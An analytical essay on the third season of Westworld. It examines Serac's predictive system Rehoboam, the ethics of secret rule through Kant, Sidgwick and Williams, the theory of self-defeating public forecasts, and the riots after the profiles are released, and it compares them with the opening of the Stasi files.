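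About ten years after the brothers' first success, Dempsey Sr. visited one of their laboratories and found hundreds of people, including Jean-Mi, in containers like cells. Serac defended the place as a mercy. He said Rehoboam would have sent these people to their deaths, whereas he could help them by changing their DNA and personalities. Barría-Rodríguez writes that Rehoboam contains troublesome people and does not eliminate them. That may be true of the later policy, but it can't be true of the whole history if the Wiki's summary of this conversation is right.

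Reconditioning makes inmates question their purpose, their identity and what is real, so that Serac's staff can reshape their lives and return them to the planned society. The A.V. Club's *Secrets are revealed in an unrevealing way on Westworld* compared the process to *A Clockwork Orange*, in which the state conditions a violent young man to feel sick at the thought of violence. Caleb is arguably worse off because, unlike that man, he doesn't remember who he was or know what was done to him.

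The Ringer's *The Host Revolution on ‘Westworld’ Will Be Led by a Human* (2020) puts the treatment's success rate at about 10%. Those for whom it failed went into suspended animation, and Den of Geek reports that thousands of them lie in the facility in Sonora, Mexico. When Caleb objects, Solomon tells him that this is the best case.

Jean-Mi was one of the failures. Serac had caught him using the system to explore scenarios, including one where he killed Dempsey. The Spool describes him as frozen at the centre of Solomon's mainframe, and the building still plays a recorded message in which Serac welcomes him back and tells him his flaws are gone.

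When Dempsey later threatened to tell the public about the laboratory, Serac answered that exposure led to human extinction in every projection. He then showed Dempsey the wreck of Dempsey's own jet, told him he had not survived the crash, and murdered him. Serac had locked up his brother in Sonora partly for considering the same murder, so if the test had been danger to other people, Serac belonged there too.

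Caleb was one of the first people Serac successfully reconditioned. He and his friend Francis had left the army after an attack in Crimea killed the rest of their unit. The system then used them to hunt other outliers. It assigned them captures through Rico, and drugs made them believe they were still soldiers. Caleb remembers their last captive as an enemy leader, but the man was really Whitman, the head of the company that supplied the drugs, who had become an outlier by asking too many questions.

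Whitman warned Caleb that Francis would probably get instructions through Rico to kill him. Francis admitted that he had, and he was about to kill Caleb when Caleb killed him. Caleb's treatment then replaced this memory with one in which the enemy killed Francis. Caleb's grief now rests on that false memory, and he has no idea what the dying Liam Dempsey Jr. means by "You did it."

The 10% success figure seems to measure only whether outliers stopped being a problem. Caleb counted as a success, although he came out poor and lonely, with a forecast of suicide. Even by that measure, the success did not last, since he later leads the attack on Incite and orders Rehoboam to erase itself.

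### Steering, deception and force

Every government steers how people live, as defenders of the system could point out. Steering changes people's options but leaves them to choose. Caleb can apply for an office job, even though no employer will take him. Deception is different because it gives people false beliefs, such as Caleb's belief that he was still in the army. Force takes the choice away, by locking people up or threatening something so terrible that they have to obey.

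Serac uses deception and threats in his meeting with the president of Brazil. He describes a conflict developing in the north of the country. When the president objects that his intelligence service has not reported one, Serac replies that it knows only what he wants it to know. According to the Westworld Wiki, he demands an end to extraction that is causing trouble in the region. Barría-Rodríguez reports that Serac threatens to devalue the currency and remove the president from power. Signal Horizon's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5, Genre, Recap and Review* describes a more brutal threat, in which Serac will arrange a coup, the president's family will die, and Serac will return in six weeks to talk to the new leader.

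Preventing a war is a good aim, and the president may well have ignored polite advice. But Serac had kept him ignorant. An honest warning with evidence might have been enough, and the scene gives no sign that Serac had tried one.

According to Solomon, steering alone left the world collapsing in every projection, and the forecasts improved only when outliers started to disappear. Crediting Rehoboam's "guidance" with preventing collapse therefore leaves out the force that, by his own machine's account, Serac's plan needs to work. For the same reason, Serac can't dismiss Sonora as an excess unrelated to his main idea.

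That still does not justify everything he did. Solomon says that using outliers to round up other outliers was the most *efficient* method, which is a much weaker claim than that it was the only one. The argument did not require drugging two veterans or setting one of them to kill the other. Justifying the deception also requires assuming that people would never accept the system if they knew about it. Serac is sure of this, but he killed Dempsey instead of testing it.

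Serac could also have offered outliers treatment that they were free to refuse, or told them what Rehoboam expected them to do and let them help to avoid it. The season never shows him doing either. The finale's forecast weakens his excuse that there was no time. It puts the end of humanity at least half a century away, which would leave time to try milder methods, although the mass deaths predicted for the first decade would make trying them frightening.

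Inverse suggests one milder method by comparing Serac with Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories. Seldon invents psychohistory, a science that forecasts the behaviour of enormous populations, and tries to influence society without controlling each person. This is possible because individual quirks tend to cancel out. If a million people each have an independent 1% chance of committing a violent crime this year, about 10,000 will, give or take a couple of hundred, though nobody can say which ones. A government could reduce that number by paying for schools and addiction clinics, without keeping files on individuals.

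Seldon's plan also requires secrecy, since one of the rules Inverse lists is that the population must not know about psychohistory. And Serac has a good answer to the comparison, which is that averages don't protect against one person with a nuclear bomb. Asimov saw this difficulty too, and invented the Mule, a mutant who can control other people's emotions and wrecks Seldon's plan because no one could have predicted him from statistics.

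The best reason to watch individuals at all is that a rare one could kill millions. But there are far fewer bombs than people, so guarding the bombs would be easier. That reason also doesn't apply to Whitman, who only asked questions, or to the many poor and mentally ill people Serac put into suspended animation.

### How much survival can justify

The claim that survival outweighs the harm to outliers looks very strong if you simply count lives. Suppose the world has 8 billion people, Serac keeps 8,000 outliers in suspended animation, and this is as bad for them as death. The expected number of lives saved equals the number lost if the programme reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million, since a millionth of 8 billion is 8,000. Serac believes the reduction is vastly greater than that. If future generations count as well, an even smaller reduction would be enough.

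But the same sum would justify almost anything. Reducing the risk by one in a thousand would justify confining 8 million people. Nobody could measure a change that small in the risk of an event that has never happened, so the sum depends entirely on trusting Rehoboam's forecasts. Whoever controls the forecasts can use the sum to justify whatever he already wants to do.

Another objection, which does not depend on the numbers, is that Jean-Mi and the others in Sonora lose everything for the good of other people and never agreed to it. Barría-Rodríguez calls Serac radically paternalistic. Paternalism means restricting people for their own good, so the word may fit when Rehoboam keeps someone away from a ruinous marriage or career, but it does not fit what happened in Sonora.

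TV Obsessive argued that the brothers' plan is dangerous because nobody can claim to know what is best for the entire human race. This is not very convincing against Serac's minimum demand, that humanity survive, since almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. It is much more convincing against the rest of what Rehoboam does. Rehoboam advises against marriages and decides who gets promoted, which involves applying a detailed view of how people should live, and the need to survive is not enough to justify that view.

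### Counterrevolution and eugenics

In the Chilean journal *Atenea*, Barría-Rodríguez places Serac in the conservative tradition and calls Rehoboam "the culminating machine of the counterrevolution". He mainly compares Serac to Thomas Hobbes, the 17th-century English philosopher who defended absolute government, and to Edmund Burke and Joseph de Maistre, two leading opponents of the French Revolution.

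Hobbes is the most convincing of the three. He argued that when everyone follows their own opinion about good and evil, disagreement leads to hatred, then fighting and finally war, so people should obey a power strong enough to protect them. Serac says much the same about the world that destroyed Paris. But Rehoboam's subjects, unlike Hobbes's, do not know that they have a ruler. Hobbes also held that subjects have a duty to obey only as long as the ruler can protect them. By that standard, the outliers owe Serac nothing, because they get no protection at all.

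Burke fits less well. Barría-Rodríguez cites his view that people who cannot restrain their own appetites need an outside power to do it, and Rehoboam is such a power. But Burke distrusted people who redesign society from an abstract plan, and he defended customs that had developed over centuries. Serac boasts of replacing improvised history with a planned one, and his machine is less than 20 years old. Barría-Rodríguez admits that conservatives since Burke have rejected this sort of planning from above, but answers that Serac has no utopia in mind and only wants to hold back chaos. That makes Serac's aims conservative, but his methods look more like those of the revolutionaries Burke attacked.

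Maistre wanted the counterrevolution to be the opposite of a revolution, a return to calm under a king. Serac also longs for calm, but Maistre thought that God directed history, while Serac builds a god because he has concluded that there isn't one.

A better comparison is with the American founders. Barría-Rodríguez cites the historian Richard Hofstadter, who wrote that they hoped to keep the peace by setting interest against interest in a "harmonious system of mutual frustration". Rico similarly sets outliers against outliers. But the founders also meant their checks to restrain the government, and no outlier can restrain Serac.

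The finale shows riots, a burning city and Rehoboam's forecast of humanity's collapse, but not the collapse itself, so Barría-Rodríguez goes too far when he writes that the end of the season confirms that humanity would collapse without paternalism. His reading is more useful for explaining why the images in "Genre" put a barricade next to a bombed city. Serac regards revolt as another kind of disaster, whatever the rebels are asking for, so a man like Whitman can become a target.

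Faucheux, writing in the journal of the Science Fiction Research Association, instead sees technology serving "a eugenic population control system to maximize labor". Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. The evidence for the eugenic part of this reading is strong. Solomon says that removing outliers also ensured they left no descendants, and the episode "Genre" includes prohibitions on outliers having children. Rehoboam advises against marriage for Caleb, whose mother had schizophrenia, and Serac confined a brother with the same illness.

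Many historical eugenicists talked about improving the race, whereas Serac wants fewer people whom his machine can't predict. In practice the difference is small, because he also assumes that an undesirable trait runs in families and stops the people who have it from having children. Barría-Rodríguez mentions this ban only briefly, as part of the logic of containment. Faucheux is right to treat it as central, because it extends Serac's control from what living outliers do to who is born.

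The evidence that Rehoboam exists to maximise labour is much weaker. Faucheux is right that the system serves the rich, and Dempsey Sr. did back it to make money. But Faucheux says its data came from Delos, when it came from Incite, and so confuses two companies with different aims. Serac's stated goal is stability, and he is willing to waste a lot of labour to get it. Rehoboam keeps Caleb out of work he could probably learn to do, and Serac leaves thousands of adults asleep in a Mexican warehouse, which a planner trying to maximise labour would not do.

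## Why the plan had to stay secret

Serac killed Liam Dempsey Sr. to stop him from telling the public about the laboratory. He pointed to projections in which exposure always ended in extinction, but did not explain why. One possible reason is that people who know a forecast can act on it and make it wrong, but this is mostly a reason to hide forecasts about individuals. Another is that people might refuse the plan if they knew about it, and only this reason could justify hiding the whole system.

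### Forecasts that people can read

According to Perdomo, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. If farmers read that wheat will be expensive next year, they may plant more of it, and the price will fall.

Morgenstern was too pessimistic. A public prediction, a forecast known to the people whose behaviour it describes, can often still be correct if the forecaster allows for their reactions in advance. Grunberg and Modigliani proved this for the price of an ordinary commodity in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon proved it the same year for election polls, which can change how people vote.

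Suppose a radio station forecasts what share of a city's drivers will use a tunnel tomorrow, and drivers avoid the tunnel when they expect it to be crowded. If the station announces a share p, the share who then use the tunnel is f(p). The forecast is correct if p = f(p), and mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. For example, if f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, then 80% of drivers use the tunnel when the station announces that nobody will, and only 32% do when it announces 80%. Solving p = 0.8 − 0.6p gives p = 0.5, so a forecast of 50% is correct.

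A correct forecast exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in behaviour. A forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so the error, f(p) − p, is zero or more at p = 0 and zero or less at p = 1. Because the error also changes continuously, it must be zero for some forecast from 0 to 1. Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general version of this argument, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as did Simon.

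The forecaster still has to find the right number. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. Trial and error sometimes helps. If the station announces 80% on the first day and then always announces the previous day's result, its forecasts are 80%, 32%, 61%, 44%, 54% and so on, approaching 50%. But if f(p) = 1 − p, the forecasts alternate between 80% and 20% forever, even though 50% would have been right from the start.

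Richer data may make it harder to publish a correct prediction. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Rehoboam uses almost every kind of data, so publishing everything it has calculated would be much riskier than publishing one traffic figure.

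### The person who does the opposite

The problem changes if the forecaster is predicting one woman who hates being predicted, instead of the drivers. The forecaster has to tell her either that she will use the tunnel or that she won't, and she always does the opposite. Either forecast will be wrong, so no public prediction about her can be correct. The earlier proof does not apply because there is no possible forecast between yes and no.

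Giving her a percentage does not solve the problem if she uses the tunnel whenever the forecast is below 50% and avoids it otherwise. As in the charity example, the station could toss a coin each morning, tell her either 49% or 51%, and look accurate over a year. But the forecasts would be useless for planning her day, because the coin toss would determine her route. Perdomo shows that forecasts can match outcomes on average and still explain none of the variation in what people do.

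A crowd of people like her may be easier to forecast than she is. Suppose a million drivers each avoid the tunnel once the forecast share of drivers using it reaches a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If the forecast is 50%, the half million drivers with higher limits take the tunnel, and the forecast is correct. Because the drivers switch at different points, the total changes smoothly. If they all had the same limit, they would switch together and be as hard to forecast as one person.

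After the profiles are released, Rehoboam could still forecast, for example, how many people will leave their jobs, as long as its model includes the effect of what they have read. Its forecast about one person who has read their own profile would be much less reliable.

Even so, few people would defy every forecast. Caleb has a good reason to prove the forecast of his suicide wrong, but he would have no reason to defy a forecast that he will live to be old, so that forecast could be made public and still come true even if the first could not. If Incite had to publish its forecasts and still wanted them to come true, it would often have to plan lives that people were willing to live, a restriction Serac avoids by keeping the forecasts secret.

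The contrary woman is still predictable. Anyone who knows her habit can write down what she will do after hearing the forecast, and will be right as long as she does not see the note. Similarly, Rehoboam could predict how people will react to their profiles, as long as nobody shows them the new prediction. Releasing the profiles may spoil the forecasts people have read, but it does not by itself make anyone unpredictable.

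Some people instead copy what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. Palacio-Vera calls them "trackers", and calls people who do the opposite of what they expect from everyone else, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, "hermits". If people will riot only when they expect most others to riot, then "nobody will riot" and "everybody will riot" can both be correct public predictions, and whoever makes the announcement chooses which one comes true.

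Palacio-Vera concludes that the main obstacle with trackers is getting them to believe the forecaster. This gives Serac a reason to be open, because a trusted public forecast of calm could keep a nervous city calm. He could not use Rehoboam this way while hiding what it did, and people who had just discovered the deception would be unlikely to trust it.

There is a better technical argument for hiding how Rehoboam judges people. If Caleb knew that visiting the pier counted against him, he could stay away or leave his phone at home. Incite could then infer less about his state of mind from his movements and might miss a real danger. This argument supports concealing what goes into a score, but people could still know that the score exists.

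### What psychohistory requires

Public ignorance is one rule of Asimov's psychohistory. In *Westworld Season 3 is just a lazier version of Isaac Asimov's Foundation*, Britt adds that the forecasts must cover about three generations and that there must be billions of people. Britt admits that judging Serac by another story's rules is not quite fair, but still objects that the brothers have been working for less than 30 years, which is too short.

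Britt mainly objects that Serac breaks the rule about ignorance by hunting outliers, which creates people who know about the system. Whitman understands it well enough to explain it to Caleb and Francis, and Britt thinks there could have been hundreds of similar conversations. Britt also complains that Rehoboam stands in a huge public building, but, as Nolan pointed out, visitors learn nothing by looking at it.

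The charge about outliers is much stronger. Serac can silence the people he catches by altering their memories or keeping them asleep, but their captors may have heard too much, so he has to drug the captors and alter their memories too. The staff who do this then know part of the secret themselves, so he has to trust more people as he silences more.

Asimov's rule is also stricter than it needs to be. He wrote the original stories in the 1940s, before Grunberg and Modigliani published their proof. Seldon forecasts enormous crowds, and a public prediction about a crowd can be correct. Serac tries to forecast individuals, who can more easily make a forecast wrong by reading it, so he needs the rule more than Seldon does.

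### Kant's publicity test

None of this explains why Serac had to hide the system itself. A government could announce that a machine forecasts people's lives, publish rules for how employers may use the results, and keep each person's forecast sealed. Examiners similarly publish the syllabus but not the questions. To justify hiding the system, Serac would have to argue that people would reject it if they knew about it.

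Immanuel Kant treated that kind of secrecy as a sign of injustice. In "Perpetual Peace" (1795), he argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing the rule behind it would provoke universal opposition and defeat its purpose. He thought everyone would oppose a plan only if it threatened everyone with injustice. One of his examples is a large state that means to conquer a smaller one lying between its territories. If it announced this, the small states would unite against it or rival powers would try to take the smaller state themselves.

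Serac's maxim is roughly that a private company may decide what work people can do and lock up anyone its machine can't predict. By his own account he cannot announce this, so the maxim appears to fail. He could object that not everyone would oppose the system, because people with good profiles might welcome it. But a good position protects nobody, since the system harmed even Whitman, who ran a company; Jean-Mi, who helped design the machine; and Dempsey, who paid for it.

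The test can show that a plan is unjust but cannot show that one is just, because, as Kant pointed out, a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans. If Serac had enough soldiers to run Rehoboam openly, the outliers in Sonora would be no better off.

Kant also thought that rebellion failed the test. A people founding a state could not announce that they might later use force against its ruler, because he would then not be the ruler. This seems to count against Dolores, who plots under a false name and secretly replaces people with copies of herself, but Kant had in mind a publicly known ruler who can openly threaten to punish rebels. Rehoboam's subjects never agreed to its rule and do not know about it, so it is hard to see what agreement a revolt would break.

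### Sidgwick's secret morality

The 19th-century English philosopher Henry Sidgwick offers Serac more support. As a utilitarian, he held that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. On that view, secrecy can change whether an action is right by changing its consequences. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick accepted that it may be right to do secretly what would be wrong to do openly, and to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. He even concluded that utilitarians should keep this opinion comparatively secret.

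Serac could argue on utilitarian grounds that his deception is right because it keeps people alive, and that revealing it would be wrong because people would panic. But Sidgwick called his conclusions about secrecy paradoxical and hedged them heavily. He was partly concerned with exceptions to useful rules, which may do no harm if they remain rare. Serac's deception is hardly a rare exception, since it affects almost everyone's work and relationships for years.

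Sidgwick also noted that concealment usually damages the deceiver's own honesty, and that society cannot discourage harmful acts it does not know about. He thought a lasting conflict between the morality of a few and everyone else's was so harmful that an enlightened utilitarian would usually try to end it, but Serac shows no sign of preparing people for the truth.

Sidgwick's boldest claim applies only where someone can reasonably expect perfect secrecy. If the chance of a major leak were just 5% a year, Serac's secret would have about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years (0.95^20) and less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. A utilitarian who intends to run the system indefinitely must therefore assume that exposure is almost certain. Exposure may also do more harm the later it comes, because people will have made more decisions based on false beliefs.

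Sidgwick's view of rebellion supports Dolores more than Kant's does. He observed that people commonly think rebellion is sometimes necessary, but also think states should always resist it and severely punish the leaders of failed revolts. He thought both opinions could be useful, because people would rebel for bad reasons if they weren't threatened with punishment. By that reasoning, Dolores could be right to revolt even if it were useful for most people to condemn her.

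### "Government House" and Serac's reply

The philosopher Bernard Williams called this sort of secret rule "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors. In 1982, he and the economist Amartya Sen described it as a utilitarian elite controlling a society whose majority may not share the elite's beliefs. The name suits the scene in which Serac, an unelected foreigner, tells Brazil's president what to do about a dispute inside the country.

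Sen and Williams also asked how such an elite could know what people really want. The institutions that try to find out will change people's preferences in the process. This is a serious problem for Rehoboam, because a man in Caleb's position may stop wanting better work after being refused it for years. Serac could then cite his lack of ambition in Incite's records as evidence that the system suited him.

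De Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick against Williams in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They argued that if consequences decide what is right, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what would be wrong in the open. Brad Hooker, who had argued in an earlier book that moral rules must meet a publicity requirement, replied to them in *Publicity in morality*.

Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguishes three versions of that requirement. Under the mildest, a moral theory fails only if it could require everyone not to believe it, and under a stricter one, it fails if it could require even one person not to. The strictest, from John Rawls, requires a theory that everyone could accept and openly acknowledge to each other. Serac's doctrine passes the mildest version, because he believes it himself, but fails the other two. Eggleston rejects all three as unreasonably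 demanding and argues that they assume what they are supposed to prove. A theory could be true even if it would be better for some people not to believe it.

Serac has a strong reply. If exposure really would lead to extinction, an absolute ban on secret rule would mean letting everyone die to avoid deceiving them. Kant was also too quick to assume that universal opposition must come from injustice. Frightened people may resist a quarantine that would save their lives, and a government might be right to keep an outbreak quiet for a week if that were the only way to prevent a stampede.

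But Eggleston is defending moral theories. Even if Serac's theory were true and best kept secret, Serac would still need to show that he was entitled to rule by it. The quarantine example also depends on a real disease, which doctors outside the government can confirm. Serac's secrecy prevents outsiders from checking his forecast of extinction. He could have shown the projections to a few independent scientists sworn to secrecy, much as some parliaments let a handful of members inspect the work of intelligence agencies. A scientist might have talked, but Serac was already running that risk by using drugged veterans to kidnap a man who knew about the system.

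## The release of the profiles and the chaos that followed

Serac lets no outsider check his projections, but in "Genre" Dolores sends everyone in the world their own profile, with no warning and nobody to explain it.

### From Liam's key to everyone's phone

Liam, who is Dolores's prisoner, tries to escape by injecting Caleb with Genre, a party drug that makes life feel like a series of film styles. An Amber Alert, the American public warning about an abducted child, then stops their driverless car, and Serac's men close in. Liam thinks he is about to die and hands over his private key so that Dolores can take control of the car. The host copy of Connells, who is holding Bernard captive at Incite, uses the same key to open Rehoboam. He first sends Dolores the file on Serac, which Signal Horizon took to be what she had been looking for.

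On a subway train, the group argues about the other files. Liam warns that people will cause chaos if they learn what the system knows about them. Ash and her friend Giggles want to hear their predictions anyway, and Liam tells them bleak things about themselves and their families. He says society is built on hope. Caleb replies that it is "false hope" and describes how soldiers in his unit trapped rats in drums of water. According to The Spool's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5 Recap*, the rats drowned at once in shallow water, but in a fuller drum they swam for hours because they thought they could climb out.

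Caleb's story about the rat is a poor argument for the release. Knowing that it can't get out won't save a trapped rat, but if there is a way out, hope keeps the rat swimming long enough to find it. Caleb's forecast is more like the case where escape is possible, because it depends partly on employers who could change their minds. Culturess' *Westworld season 3 episode 5 review* wondered whether the drug helps explain why he is so insistent. According to Stamp's *Westworld episode 5 season 3 recap*, he is already having second thoughts by the end of the episode.

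Dolores phones the Connells copy, and he sends everyone their profile. He tells Bernard that "the right information, at the right time, is deadlier than any weapon". Culturess instead saw Dolores as a digital Robin Hood who returns stolen data to its owners. The release could be both an attack and a return of stolen data, since people may well have a right to records that could hurt them. But the remark about weapons makes it hard to treat the disorder as an accident.

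The profiles mix predictions, personal judgments and health information. The Ringer's *Who Can Stop Dolores on ‘Westworld’?* (2020) describes passengers learning how they will die and what other people think of them. One man finds out that his colleagues consider him "loud" and "flaky". According to Signal Horizon, other entries cover depression, a predisposition to Alzheimer's disease and whether someone is a good parent. The man could ask his colleagues whether they see him that way, and a doctor could test for some inherited risks, but a forecast of how someone will die is much harder to check.

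The passengers see nothing on screen about how certain these forecasts are or what assumptions they rest on. This is a serious omission, because Rehoboam made them on the assumption that it would keep deciding who gets a job or a promotion. Dolores is trying to end that control, so many of the forecasts may have been out of date when people opened them.

Dolores doesn't offer a remedy either. A woman who learns that employers have been turning her down because of her profile can't make them reconsider, and she has nobody to appeal to, since Incite's public face is a prisoner on a train and hardly anyone has heard of Serac. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5 Review* pointed out that people usually ask you to sit down before giving you bad news, and don't shout it across a crowded subway. Caleb had received his own profile in much better conditions, from Dolores in person, with an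 explanation and an offer of money.

### The first reactions

When the group leaves the station, Los Angeles is already in disorder, with fights, broken windows and hijacked cars. Caleb is still drugged and so an unreliable witness, but Bernard and his bodyguard Stubbs also see people panicking and rioting outside Incite.

Not everyone riots. Stamp noticed a man in the background of a later scene standing ankle-deep in the water, looking out to sea. The scenes mostly show people smashing things, so viewers can't know how many others went home. The A.V. Club's *Westworld spends some time with the man behind the machine* found the reaction unconvincing, because strangers get a link to a computer's poor assessment of them and promptly go crazy. The complaint is fair as far as the pacing goes, since the episode gives people only minutes to read a long, unfamiliar document, believe it and decide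 to attack something.

Three later events are more informative than the crowd scenes, because viewers know something about the people involved.

Liam insults his captors near the pier where Rehoboam expects Caleb to kill himself. "The system isn't the prison. You are," he says, and complains that people like them can be neither fixed nor got rid of. Ash shoots him, telling him that she has a choice after all. She has an obvious reason to be angry with him, since he runs Incite and she has just learned what it predicted for her. But she may also be reacting to his insults, or to the predictions themselves. The killing is weak evidence of her freedom, because a system that expected the worst of her might well have predicted it.

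In "Decoherence", William's psychiatrist receives her profile and kills herself, as The A.V. Club's *Death and explosions and self-flagellation on a disconnected Westworld* recounts. The profile predicted drug abuse and sexual misconduct, but neither was inevitable. The mob had nothing to do with her death, and nobody had paid her to do anything. As a successful doctor, she also had less reason than Caleb to feel cheated by the system. Her death is therefore the season's clearest evidence that a profile's content could do harm by itself.

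By the time Bernard and Stubbs arrive at her hospital, the staff have gone and William is still attached to his virtual-reality therapy equipment. The episode doesn't explain why they left. They may have been upset by what they read or gone to look after their families. Either way, the patients suffer because so many employees received the news on the same day. The hospital could have managed if only a few had left at a time.

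### Who paid for the riots

The unrest is much worse by the finale, when Caleb returns to a Los Angeles full of burning cars and riot police. In the Westworld Wiki's summary of *Crisis Theory*, a riot-control robot fires tear gas, Ash wants to cut off the city's power, and the crowd breaks through the police line around Incite. Somebody shoots Giggles, and Ash stays with him while Caleb goes on alone.

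The Hong Kong protests of 2019 and 2020 inspired these scenes. They began in opposition to a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, and the protesters' demands grew to include universal suffrage and an inquiry into police conduct. The finale shows far more of its crowds' fighting than of their demands. As a result, viewers may see only a breakdown of order, even though some of the people in the street may have had a reasonable demand, such as the right to know who had been deciding their future.

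Dolores's money complicates things further. Nussbaum wrote in *Deus Ex* that the violence eventually turns out to be a series of "false flag operations", which Dolores funds and directs as cover for her attempts to reach Rehoboam. Other accounts support part of this:

- Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 8 Review* describes a "bought-and-paid-for mob" that distracts the police, with Giggles and Ash steering the crowd.
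- TV Tropes' *Recap / Westworld S 03 E 08 Crisis Theory* reports that Dolores uses the Rico app to bribe protesters to keep the riots going.
- Nerd Union's *“Crisis Theory” Westworld Season 3 Episode 8* mentions only guards whom she hires through Rico to escort Caleb.
- The Daily Dot has her offering larger fees on Rico to get rioters out of the way.

These accounts differ on what Dolores paid for, though she could have paid for all of it at different times. None shows that she paid for the riots from the start. Paying protesters to *keep up* a riot implies they were already rioting. The disorder in "Genre" begins minutes after the release, and nothing in that episode suggests Dolores had hired anyone to start it. Nussbaum is probably right that Dolores used the riots as cover, but wrong if she meant that they were entirely staged.

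The finale's timeline doesn't show how much of the unrest was paid for, because Dolores's arrangements could have been running without her. The city is already burning when Caleb arrives with her mind still in his pocket, but her virtual assistant is guiding him through an earpiece at the time.

The Hale copy also bribes some of the people Dolores has hired, this time to attack Dolores, who then offers a sniper among them triple pay to shoot the other two and leave. According to Den of Geek, Dolores says that it took money to build this world and will take money to tear it down. Rico, the app she uses, is also Serac's own tool. Anyone rioting for a fee on it is still doing what a distant planner wants, so the later riots are poor evidence of how people behave once nobody is directing them.

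### Four explanations for the disorder

Any of several changes could have caused trouble after the release. People read disturbing forecasts, they learned that a company had been controlling their lives, and the system that had steered them began to fail. Dolores was also paying some of them. Of these, only the system's failure supports Serac's claim that humanity needs Rehoboam.

If the forecasts themselves caused the disorder, Rehoboam was partly to blame, because without Incite there would have been no profiles to read. The lesson would be about how to deliver bad news, or whether to deliver it to people who had not asked for it. This explanation fits the psychiatrist best. If it is right, people with good profiles should have stayed calm. Barría-Rodríguez thought they did, and compared them to the natural conservatives described by the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who have work and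 interests of their own and do not need anyone to stir up their dreams of a better world.

Even people with good profiles could be upset to discover that Rehoboam had controlled their lives. A manager with an excellent profile might realise that Rehoboam had arranged her promotions and held back a better candidate to make room for her. She could no longer be sure that she had earned anything.

People who riot because they have been deceived are reacting to a real wrong, and their anger does not show that they cannot govern themselves. Their anger would count against Serac's secrecy, which left them to reconsider years of failures and rejections in a single afternoon. Liam's death fits this explanation fairly well, because Ash attacks the man in charge and leaves the others on the beach alone.

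Of the possible explanations for the riots, only the loss of Rehoboam's guidance would support Serac. On this view, Rehoboam had been keeping violent or reckless people apart, directing them into harmless work and calming disputes before they spread, and trouble followed once it stopped. But people who lost that guidance should have taken longer than a few minutes to become dangerous, so the first riots came too early for this explanation. It could account for some of the later ones.

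Rehoboam also kept running until Caleb's final command, and Serac could use it throughout the following episodes. The fires that Caleb and Maeve watch afterwards had started before the command, so switching the system off can't have caused them. The season doesn't show how people managed without Rehoboam. A scene after the finale's credits takes place much later, apparently by years, but it shows only Bernard waking up covered in dust.

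A fairer test would have separated the causes. Suppose Incite had three similar cities. In the first, it announces that Rehoboam exists but keeps the profiles sealed. In the second, it sends people their forecasts as if they came from a routine health check and does not mention steering. In the third, it turns the steering off without telling anyone. Riots in the third city would be evidence for Serac's view, although they might show only that people had grown dependent on the machine. Riots in the first would show the effect of broken trust, and riots in the second would show the effect of bad news.

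### "Base selves" and broken loops

The characters describe what they see in the street differently. Liam says that people have already gone back to their "base selves", while another line says that Dolores is taking them off their loops. The Spool attributes that line to Dolores, but The Ringer and The A.V. Club attribute it to Bernard. Either way, it fits her view, because she tells Serac at the end of the episode that it is time everyone woke up.

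Liam assumes that people are violent when nobody controls them. But the people outside the station had lived under Rehoboam until a few minutes earlier, and some had just read how they would die. Their behaviour shows how people react to a terrible shock after years of being steered, which is little evidence of how they would have turned out if nobody had steered them. Liam also has a motive to believe his theory, because it makes his family's business look like a public service.

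Dolores also judges too quickly. Breaking a loop stops a person from repeating the old routine, but what they do next may not be a considered choice. A man who runs out of a station and breaks a window may have no more control over himself than he did the day before. Her comparison with the hosts is also weak because she had years of recovered memories to help her understand what the park had done to her, and she now expects strangers to reach the same understanding from a phone message.

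Culturess argued that fighting and looting will not persuade the system's supporters to give people more freedom. If Dolores wanted to prove Liam wrong about human nature, abruptly releasing the profiles worldwide was a bad way to do it.

### The Stasi files

East Germans went through something comparable after the fall of the Berlin Wall. In 1989 their secret police, the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 150,000 unofficial informers in a country of about 16 million people. Its surviving records fill more than 100 kilometres of shelves. Under a method the Stasi called *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", officers also secretly ruined the careers and friendships of people they considered hostile. A victim might fail repeatedly at work without learning that the Stasi had arranged it, much as Caleb is turned down for jobs without knowing why.

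In 1990 Germans argued about whether to open the Stasi's files, destroy them or lock them away. Lothar de Maizière, East Germany's last prime minister, was among those who feared that people would kill the informers who had betrayed them. Parliament opened the files anyway, under a law that took effect at the end of December 1991, and the first people read their files in January 1992. Individuals have since made more than three million applications to see files, and the feared wave of revenge killings did not happen.

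The disclosures still did serious harm. Vera Wollenberger, a dissident who had become a member of parliament, learned that her husband had informed on her, and she divorced him. Another member of parliament, Gerhard Riege, killed himself in February 1992 after his past contact with the Stasi became public. As in *Westworld*, the danger included despair as well as violence against others.

The Stasi archive's procedure was very different from Dolores's. Readers had to apply and prove who they were. Archive staff prepared each file and blacked out private information about other victims, and readers could then ask for the real names behind informers' code names. Angry readers also had better options than vandalism, because public employers checked whether their staff had worked with the Stasi and dismissed many who had, and victims could use their files as evidence when they sought compensation.

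Many people never applied to read their files. In *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation* (2022), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the historian Dagmar Ellerbrock studied people who had decided not to. Some thought the contents no longer mattered to their lives, and others feared learning that a friend, relative or colleague had informed on them. Dolores released the profiles without giving people that choice.

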